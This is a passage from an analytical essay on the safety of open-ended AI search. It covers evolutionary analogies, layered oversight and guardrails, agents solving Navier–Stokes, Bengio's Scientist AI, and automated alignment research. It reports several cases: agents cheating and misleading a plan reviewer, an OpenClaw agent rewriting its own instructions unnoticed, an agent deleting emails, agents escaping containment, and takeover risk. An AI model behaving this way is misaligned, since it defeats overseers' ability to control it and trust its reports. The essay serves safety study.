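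Ecoffet and colleagues see value in people's ability to depart from evolution's incentives. Human reason evolved because it helped people to reproduce, but people now use it to question their own desires and pursue other aims. A society organised purely to maximise reproduction would have to give up love, justice and most intellectual life as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from people outgrowing the incentives that produced them, so it may be desirable for AI agents to outgrow theirs.

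Alignment researchers, who try to make an AI's goals match what people want, see the same history as a warning. Evolution rewarded reproduction for billions of years, yet humans, its most intelligent product, now pursue other goals. Similarly, an agent that developers rewarded for being helpful could find its own purposes and come to treat helpfulness much as people treat reproduction.

The warning seems the better lesson. People approve of human culture by standards that the departure itself produced. An AI that had outgrown its training could also approve of the outcome, whatever had happened to people. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim that agents would outgrow their incentives in a good direction. They accept that there is fairly strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence could understand that its goal was trivial and still pursue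 it. They add that search might be more likely to produce agents with human-like morals if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are objective facts. Philosophers still disagree about moral realism, so it would be a poor basis for a safety plan.

The analogy also has a limit, because developers can inspect what a search produces and choose what to keep. Animal breeding shows how much such selection can achieve. People turned wolves into dogs, and one experiment produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production produced "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues draw a general lesson about humility from this mixed record. The examples also suggest that continued selection matters, since people chose the parents of the dogs and foxes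 in every generation, while the bees and toads spread by breeding on their own.

### Has anyone tested how controllable a search is?

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments on small, harmless systems so that researchers could learn about control before it became critical. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it many times, and let each copy continue with different random choices. Similar results across the copies would suggest that the outcome was already predictable when they split, while very different results would suggest that it depended on the random choices made afterward.

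Biologists have replayed evolution from frozen samples of bacteria. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) replayed the evolution of small programs that had to label a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. Ferguson and Lalejini restarted those three populations 100 times from each generation up to the solution and counted how often the restarts succeeded, which took roughly 37,000 extra runs.

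In one population, the chance of success jumped from 1% to 40% between generations 38 and 39. The best program's score stayed at 75%, and a perfect solution didn't appear until generation 75. In another, the chance jumped from 5% to 62% while the best score rose by one percentage point. If a dangerous ability developed in the same way, a developer who watched only the scores might get no warning. These results come from three runs on a toy problem, so they show that such hidden jumps can happen, but not how common they are.

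Replaying a search can't provide the warning either, so the method is better suited to investigating an accident than preventing one. Researchers need at least one run in which the outcome occurred, and Ferguson and Lalejini point out that the replays take longer than letting the original search finish.

Some features of an outcome may be easier to predict than others. In the digital-evolution experiments of *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), any self-copying program could in principle have become a population's common ancestor, but in most populations the ancestor was one of just three programs or a close relative of one. What evolved afterwards depended on the ancestor. These studies measured ancestry and problem-solving, and nobody seems to have published a forked test that measures the safety of a modern open-ended AI system.

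Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed giving a MAP-Elites program two lists of cells. The program would have to fill every cell on one list with excellent solutions without ever finding a high-scoring solution for a cell on the other. Success would suggest that a search could become good at designing medicines, for example, without becoming good at designing poisons.

This exact test doesn't seem to have been tried, but *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) comes close. It uses MAP-Elites to find ways of swinging a pendulum upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. The program learns a model of the pendulum and uses it to search for controllers. In each cell, it keeps the controller with the lowest predicted safety cost, using reward only to break ties. It breeds only from controllers predicted to stay out of the forbidden range entirely. The paper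 reports that this kind of planning explored widely while helping to avoid unsafe states.

Their problem was easier than the proposed test. The program could try any number of unsafe controllers, because they did no harm inside the model. It also began by taking random actions on the real system to collect data, which would be risky if the system were dangerous. Most importantly, engineers had marked the forbidden zone in advance. That takes two numbers for a pendulum, but nobody can list all dangerous discoveries before anyone has made them.

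Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposals in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, thought the problems were reasonable to work on but doubted that they were new. Shah expected that making open-ended search safe would take much the same kind of work as making powerful reinforcement learning safe, though the difficulty would differ.

### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the difference is one of kind. Their paper, which dates from 2025 and which they revised for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for safety to come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They adopt the formal definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed and try to derive the danger from it:

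1. In an open-ended system, an observer whose knowledge is frozen at any moment will always face some later artifact with a higher expected loss.
2. A higher loss means that the observer gave a lower probability to what actually happened.
3. So there is always a later artifact that the observer would have thought less likely.
4. So nobody can reliably anticipate whether the system's future artifacts will be harmful.

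The move to step 3 is a mathematical error, because what holds for a single loss needn't hold for an average. Suppose the loss is the observer's surprise in bits, −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. Here are two hypothetical artifacts.

| Artifact | Probability the observer gave to what happened | Average probability | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | always 1/2 | 50% | 1 bit |
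| Ninth | 9/10 in nine cases out of ten, otherwise 1/1,024 | 81% | 1.14 bits |

The ninth artifact has the higher expected loss, but the observer usually predicts it correctly. Sheth and colleagues could repair the argument by talking about surprise instead of probability. The example is still a useful warning. A system might be open-ended because of rare, large shocks, and people who had predicted it well for years would then be overconfident.

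Step 4 has a bigger gap. Sheth and colleagues measure harm with a separate function, h. The estimated risk of an artifact A at time t is

> Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

where Mₜ is the observer's predictive model at that time. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails if one artifact is below the threshold and a later one is above it. But both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the formula describes a danger that the observer already has some reason to suspect. It leaves out the worse case, in which the estimate stays low and the harm turns out to be high.

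The definition of open-endedness doesn't link h to the loss. Sheth and colleagues concede that novelty and learnability alone aren't enough to show that alignment will drift. Those two properties aren't enough to show that harm will occur, either.

### Why a surprising artifact need not be a dangerous one

Experts couldn't predict AlphaGo's moves, but they could predict that it would probably win, and no move on a Go board can injure anyone. However surprising its moves became, h would stay at zero. The argument therefore also needs the premise that some of the things the system could produce are dangerous. This premise is true in biology, and Sheth and colleagues' own example is a system whose scientific discoveries might make dangerous biological agents possible.

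AlphaGo is less reassuring as a model for more powerful systems. Its opponents could also predict that it would win, and this didn't help them. Predicting that a system will achieve its goal is reassuring only to people who want it to succeed. The prediction can also be wrong in situations nobody has tried, as it was when the amateurs beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

Sheth and colleagues would say that AlphaGo is predictable because it has a fixed objective, which they say open-ended systems lack. But AlphaGo is open-ended under the definition they adopt, so the lack of a fixed objective is an assumption they add to that definition. The assumption fits novelty search much better than it fits automated scientists, most of which pursue a score. This supports Shah's view. When an open-ended system has a fixed objective, the familiar questions are whether that objective is right and whether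 the system really pursues it.

Their examples from practice support the same conclusion. OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's accounts, began deleting a user's emails after the software condensed a long history to save space and dropped an instruction to ask first. The failure was serious, but it came from lost memory rather than a search for novelty. In another report, which is closer to their concern, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

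### Watching the search as it runs

The derivation assumes that the observer stops watching at some point, but real overseers can keep watching. Learnability means that their predictions of an artifact improve as its appearance gets closer, but it does not determine how good those predictions become. The table shows the expected loss just before an artifact appears, for three functions that all satisfy the definition of an open-ended system.

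| Expected loss | 10th artifact, after seeing 9 | 100th artifact, after seeing 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − t/T | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| T − t | 1 | 1 |
| T − t/2 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

In the top row, people who keep up with the system are eventually hardly surprised by new artifacts. In the bottom row, each new artifact surprises even the most careful followers more than the last one did. A developer can't tell from the definition which row describes a particular system, but could find out by experiment.

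So the derivation does establish that a single safety test can't cover everything an open-ended system will ever do. Whether repeated tests would be enough depends on the system and on how much damage an artifact can do before anyone understands it. People often learn how something works by studying it once it exists. That is soon enough for a strange Go strategy, but it could be too late for a virus that has left the laboratory or an agent that has copied itself to other computers.

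Sheth and colleagues also worry that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce, which would make accidents difficult to trace. But Ferguson and Lalejini reran their three populations exactly by reusing the same random numbers, and recorded much more detail the second time. A system that interacts with people and the internet would be much harder to rerun.

### Speed, novelty and safety

According to Sheth and colleagues, an open-ended system faces a trade-off between how fast it produces artifacts, how novel they are, and how safe they are, and improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They don't prove this, but it could happen if, for example, a system made 100 discoveries a day and its reviewers could check only ten. The developers could slow it down to ten a day, restrict it to familiar discoveries that take a tenth of the time to check, or let 90 a day through unchecked.

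The conflict comes from the fixed number of reviewers. If better tools let them check 100 discoveries a day, the developers could have more safety without giving up speed or novelty. Few systems already achieve the best possible combination of the three, and only those that do must give up some of one to gain more of another.

Their evidence is that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to over 5,400 and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that collection. This shows that a system can grow faster than its security improves, but not that it has to. Sheth and colleagues would allow more creative freedom in art and games than in drug discovery, and want developers to state openly what balance they have chosen.

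They also suggest remedies, which they describe as research directions and not complete solutions. The last column of the table gives a condition each remedy would have to meet.

| Remedy | How it would work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Layered oversight | Cheap monitors check every artifact and pass worrying ones to better monitors or people | The cheap monitors recognise new kinds of danger |
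| Constrained exploration | The search stays within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe | Behaviour that looks similar is also similarly safe |
| Complexity budget | Each artifact can be only a little more complex or novel than the last | Small, harmless steps don't add up to something dangerous |
| Lasting principles | A model checks artifacts against rules that always apply | The rules cover cases that nobody imagined |
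| Evolving overseer | A safety system keeps learning alongside the search | People can trust an overseer that may itself be open-ended |

The complexity budget is the most direct response to the bottom row of the previous table, because it limits how fast surprise can grow for people who follow the system's progress. It would also slow discovery. The evolving overseer is the most ambitious remedy and the hardest to assess. If people can't predict what an open-ended system will do, a second one isn't more predictable because it supervises the first. The overseer could still help if checking an artifact is much easier than inventing one.

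Developers can limit what a system does in the world without predicting its ideas. Sheth and colleagues recommend isolated test environments and restrictions on real-world actions while methods of oversight improve. These measures put other systems partly in AlphaGo's position, since a bad idea does less harm if nothing can act on it. They work less well when the idea itself is dangerous, or when the search produces an agent that can escape.

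### What the builders answer

Hughes and colleagues, who want to build open-ended superhuman AI, accept most of these worries. They write that open-ended systems are increasingly unpredictable by design and often lack clear objectives to adjust. They treat solutions as minimum requirements, and say people should not be trying to build a powerful system that has these problems. They also give several reasons to think the requirements fit naturally with open-endedness.

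A system stops being open-ended for people if its artifacts become too complex for them to understand, because the artifacts are then no longer learnable. A useful open-ended system therefore has to help people understand what it produces, perhaps by explaining its work or by having teaching as one of its goals.

This is only a definition, so it wouldn't stop a system that was no longer open-ended for people. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI's work might remain open-ended to the AI, which has a better memory, after people had lost track of it. They conclude that for safety the human observer must come first. The definition could become a safeguard if developers regularly tested how well people predicted the next artifacts, and stopped the search when those predictions no longer improved. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring human predictions to test whether a system is open-ended,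 but they don't propose a rule for stopping it.

Developers would also have to decide whose understanding counts, since experts can follow a system for longer than other people can. In a field such as virology, the few people able to follow the system might all work for the company that runs it.

Open-ended search may also make AI systems harder to explain. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it might invent new kinds of network, while today's methods for looking inside networks often work only on particular designs. Neuroscientists are still trying to understand the brain, which is also the product of an open-ended search. Hughes and colleagues hope that AI systems will automate much of the work of explanation, though they call this a sizeable challenge.

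Their next answer is that people's sense of what is interesting can guide the search, either directly or through a model of interestingness. They add that a good system should alert its users to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. Unlike the definition, this guidance would change what the system does, so it is a real means of control. But it steers the search towards what people find interesting, and many people would find a new way to make a virus spread interesting. To work as a safeguard, the people or model guiding the search would also have to assess danger.

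That judge would face the problem that Cao and Yang raised about new concepts, whose value may become clear only in later work. Harm could also become clear only later. A model trained on past accidents can look for more accidents of the same types, but it may be unable to recognise a danger that nobody has thought of. Hughes and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended.

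Finally, they argue that safety must adapt. New knowledge will cause problems that nobody can predict, but people may be able to solve them as they arise. They want safety to be "anti-fragile", growing stronger with each failure. That would take good monitoring, rapid coordination and governments that can change the rules quickly.

This is a sensible aim, and it describes how aviation and medicine became safer. It isn't yet a safeguard, because it doesn't specify who would notice a failure or what they would do. It also works only if people can survive and correct the failures. The permission-check experiment described earlier went well only when someone had noticed the new rule, written tests for it and kept control over which program ran. People could recover in this way from a faulty discovery or a market crash, but not from a takeover, because the AI systems would then be in charge of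 any correction.

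## Whether superhuman research needs open-ended or knowledge-seeking systems

If people could get superhuman research without open-ended or knowledge-seeking systems, they could avoid the extra risk without giving up much. Hughes and colleagues claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, which would rule this out. Events in 2026 have tested that claim, mostly in mathematics.

### The claim that open-endedness is essential

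Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person.
2. People add to knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. So a superhuman AI must also be able to keep producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from.
4. A model trained on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to acquire this ability.
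5. So developers will have to build it in, by combining foundation models with open-ended algorithms.

The argument depends on what "open-ended" means in step 3. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under the formal definition, although its only goal is to win. An AI that solved harder and harder problems set by people would probably count too, which makes the claim almost true by definition. The claim is more controversial if an open-ended system has to choose its own directions, but then steps 1 and 2 don't support it, because an AI could do every task people set better than any person without choosing its own directions.

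Superhuman work can also fail to meet the formal definition of open-endedness. Krenn and Champion describe a project in which Krenn and two physicists used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors. The AI found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers had developed over 20 to 30 years. The physicists could calculate that the designs worked, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why, so the system isn't open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues could reply that this system was superhuman at only one task, but they don't show that a more general system would be easier to learn from.

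They support step 4 by arguing that open-endedness has to come from experience. They accept that some body of data would be enough to produce a superhuman AI, since any such AI will have trained on something, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. To keep surprising and teaching people, a system must respond to what it has already produced and to what those people now believe. Written records seldom capture that process well. They recommend imitating the scientific method, in which researchers form a hypothesis, test it and use the result to form the next one.

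### The forecast that scaling would level off

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues also predicted that improvement from scaling up training on passive data, such as text from the internet, would soon level off and would not be enough to reach superhuman AI. AI progress as a whole hasn't levelled off, but developers no longer rely on passive data alone. They also train models by reinforcement learning and let them run code and check their ideas as they work. The success of these models therefore doesn't show how far passive data alone would have taken them.

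The change of method fits the argument about experience, but it gives less support to the idea that superhuman research needs open-ended algorithms, because reinforcement learning can use problems that people choose and a program grades.

Some AI developers still think current methods lack something important. In September 2026, Sakana AI (2026) introduced a group to look for alternatives. The company says that today's systems do badly in genuinely new situations, and that animals, unlike current AI, can explore out of open-ended curiosity. It accepts, though, that scaling might reach human-level general AI anyway, and says it would then still want systems that need less data and energy. That is a good reason to do the research, but it is much weaker than the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

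### How agents solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

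AI agents found the proof, but people made several of the decisions that led to it:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones.
2. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
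3. They also set some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while, they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups.

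A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. The computing cost several million dollars, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The Euler solution was an unsurprising stepping stone, since mathematicians often study the two sets of equations together and OpenAI chose the Euler problem because it was similar and seemed easier. A more surprising stepping stone was the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Quanta Magazine reports the agents relied on heavily. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down.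 Their construction fell short of the prize because the outside force it needed wasn't smooth.

So this success did depend on open-ended exploration, but people had done much of it years earlier. The agents needed a clear question, ideas to build on and a reliable way to check the answer. They didn't have to choose the problem or want knowledge for its own sake.

### Answering questions and choosing them

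Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it usually took new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified. If AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, the number of solutions could rise without much gain in understanding. The medallists add that years of training also teach people to form new questions.

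Litt (2026) argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that a solved problem is valuable partly because somebody chose it well. Litt imagines an absurd machine that conjectures every possible mathematical statement in alphabetical order, which would produce endless open problems. Another machine could prove theorems by applying rules of logic without regard to meaning. Hardly anyone would care about most of the results.

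Mathematicians disagree about the medallists' priorities. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a way to do so. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

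This dispute is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't show whether AI can choose good questions or would need curiosity to do so. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* says that deciding which questions are worth asking is one of the most distinctly human acts in research. Litt agrees that AI is arguably still worse than people at asking questions and building theories, but warns universities not to plan on that weakness lasting, because AI improves much faster than they can adapt.

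In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved came down to finding a counterexample. This apparent limit did not last. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved a general statement, the Riemann hypothesis, as Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. But people had posed that question long before, so the proof is not a good test of whether AI can choose its own questions. A better test would be to have AI systems propose questions and see which ones mathematicians still found useful years later.

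### Exploration, open-endedness and the wish to know

Arguments for open-ended AI often run together three different claims about research.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs exploration | Nobody knows in advance which attempt will work, and OpenAI's agents tried several approaches | Very little, although more variety doesn't always help |
| Research needs an open-ended process | Important ideas often come from work that looked unpromising to most people | None for science as a whole, but people can be the part of the process that chooses new directions |
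| Research needs an agent that wants knowledge | A curious agent may investigate things that look useless beforehand | Agents with a set task have solved very hard problems |

The evidence gets weaker from one row to the next. Even a search for one proof has to explore, but it can stop when it finds the proof. Science as a whole shouldn't stop there, because each answer ought to suggest new questions. But not every part of science has to be open-ended. Mathematicians could choose a question, have AI answer it, study the answer and choose another. The mathematicians and the AI together would form an open-ended system, although the AI would only work on the questions people gave it.

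Krenn and Champion, who want to recreate curiosity in machines, point out that human scientists have other motives too. Some want to beat a rival to a discovery, and some are driven by knowing they will die. Krenn and Champion also argue that scientists wouldn't be satisfied with a perfect oracle that could predict the result of every experiment, because they would want to understand how it reached its predictions. That is a convincing account of what people want from science, but people could want this understanding even if the oracle had no desire to understand anything.

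The practical drawback of dividing the work this way is that people are slow. If an AI system can answer a question in four days and people need six months to understand the answer, the system will be idle most of the time, and its owners will be tempted to let it choose the next question. People can keep choosing the questions themselves, but the research will then go more slowly.

### A scientist without goals

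Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants to avoid giving AI any goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose Scientist AI (unrelated to Sakana's The AI Scientist), a system designed to explain and predict the world. Current agents instead learn to act in the world and to please people.

Scientist AI has two parts, one that proposes theories that could explain the available data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the system should report both rather than rely on only one. In the example of the town with one of eight minerals beneath it, Scientist AI would give each mineral a 1-in-8 chance, and it would have no goal of raising any of those chances to certainty.

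Besides helping human scientists, the system could act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. The limit would have to be very strict. Suppose it is 0.1%, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day that each carry that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

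Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported that LawZero had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for the guardrail. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million, according to Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026). The money makes a serious attempt possible, but neither the funding nor the safety case is evidence that Scientist AI can match agents at research.

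The main objection is that science involves choosing experiments, and that choosing them reintroduces agency. Suppose geologists ask Scientist AI which action would tell them most about the mineral. The correct answer is to blow up the town, which yields 3 bits. The geologists can still reject this answer and drill a hole instead. But suppose a program automatically carries out whichever action Scientist AI rates as most informative, then feeds back the result and asks again. Together, the two would behave like the knowledge-seeking agent, although neither has goals by itself.

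This shows that a predictor without goals isn't enough to make a whole research system safe, but it can still help. The geologists could ask for the most informative experiment that is also very unlikely to hurt anyone, and approve each one themselves. That would work well for experiments that take a month. A laboratory that ran thousands of computer experiments a day would have to automate most approvals, and its safety would then depend on how well the system predicted harm.

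Agents seem to have an advantage in research for now, since they can test an idea and act on the result without waiting for anyone. They also carry the dangers Bengio wants to avoid. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he points to agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks or worked together towards goals nobody had given them.

### Whether to build AI-generating algorithms at all

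Clune raised this question in the 2019 paper that proposed AI-generating algorithms, and thought this approach more dangerous than building AI by hand for several reasons. The algorithms aim to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than people. Progress could come in a sudden jump if somebody happened to combine the right ingredients with enough computing power. Developers would have less control over the resulting AI's values and might not understand how it worked. A simulated world based on ruthless competition could also breed deception and violence, because both help creatures survive.

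People who go ahead anyway often argue that others will build such systems if they don't, so careful developers should get there first. Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a careless developer's has a 20% chance. If the careful developer holds back, the careless one builds a system with probability q.

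| What the careful developer does | Chance of disaster | If q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0.2q | 10% |
| Builds, and this stops the careless developer | 0.05 | 5% |
| Builds, and this has no effect on the careless developer | 0.05 + 0.19q | 14.5% |

Building first reduces the danger only if it stops or restrains the other developer (and, with these numbers, only if q is above 25%). If both developers build, the second system adds to the danger. So builders need to show that others will go ahead and also explain how their own work would change what those others do.

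It might even speed the others up. OpenAI began working on the prize problems because of a rumour about a rival team, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. That team then published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop". A badly written proof does little harm, especially when a computer has checked it, but the same pressure from rivals could lead a laboratory to skip safety tests.

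The other main argument is the expected benefit. Hughes and colleagues write that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks they face, and Sakana AI argues that great discoveries often can't be planned. Its example is liquid crystals, which a botanist discovered while studying substances from carrots. Stories like this are a good reason to let researchers follow up surprises, but they aren't evidence of how often unplanned research succeeds, because few people tell stories about surprises that led nowhere. The botanist also had an ordinary research aim at the time, so the example supports having flexible goals more than it supports having no goals.

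To justify their added risk, open-ended or knowledge-seeking systems would also have to offer benefits beyond what AI can achieve on questions that people choose. AI already seems able to achieve a great deal on such questions, judging by its work on Navier–Stokes and the new detector designs.

### Using the search to make AI safer

Builders can also point to work in which such methods improve safety. For example, Rainbow Teaming uses MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a model misbehave, with a grid that sorts the prompts by type of harm and style of attack. Developers can then train the model to resist these prompts. Variety helps because a model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

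Automated research can also help repair the weaknesses. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes work from Anthropic's fellowship programme on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

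Several benchmarks measured each fault, with a perfect score of 1. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the remaining gap a method closed:

> closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.7 closes 40% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage across all the benchmarks for a fault. That mean is zero if any benchmark score fails to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing well on only one benchmark.

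For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

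This is good evidence for automated safety research but not for open-ended search, because the agents had a fixed target and didn't explore very widely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach. The variety of ideas fell slightly during the runs while the scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues also tested what happened when a language model rejected any idea that wasn't novel enough. The table gives the novelty scores of the winning methods and the results of a separate audit, in which another model tried to provoke the fault in conversation.

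| Fault | Novelty of human ideas | Novelty, ordinary run | Novelty, with the extra check | Audit result with the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 | Worse |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 | Much better |

Asking for novelty did produce novelty, and once led to a better method. There was only one extra run per fault, so the results can't show whether asking for novelty helps in general.

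The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported successes came from cheating. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might be harder to catch.

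Some side effects may have gone unnoticed too. All ten winning methods made the small models worse at following instructions. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This time Sonnet could only create training data. It raised Opus's score on a safety audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training. A weaker model can therefore help make a stronger one safer, at least when people know how to measure the faults.

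The agents can't work on a fault that nobody has thought to measure, because they would have no score to improve. Open-ended search could be most useful here, if it found new kinds of failure that developers could turn into tests. Rainbow Teaming does this only in part, because people choose the types of harm in its grid, and a new type of failure would have no cell of its own.
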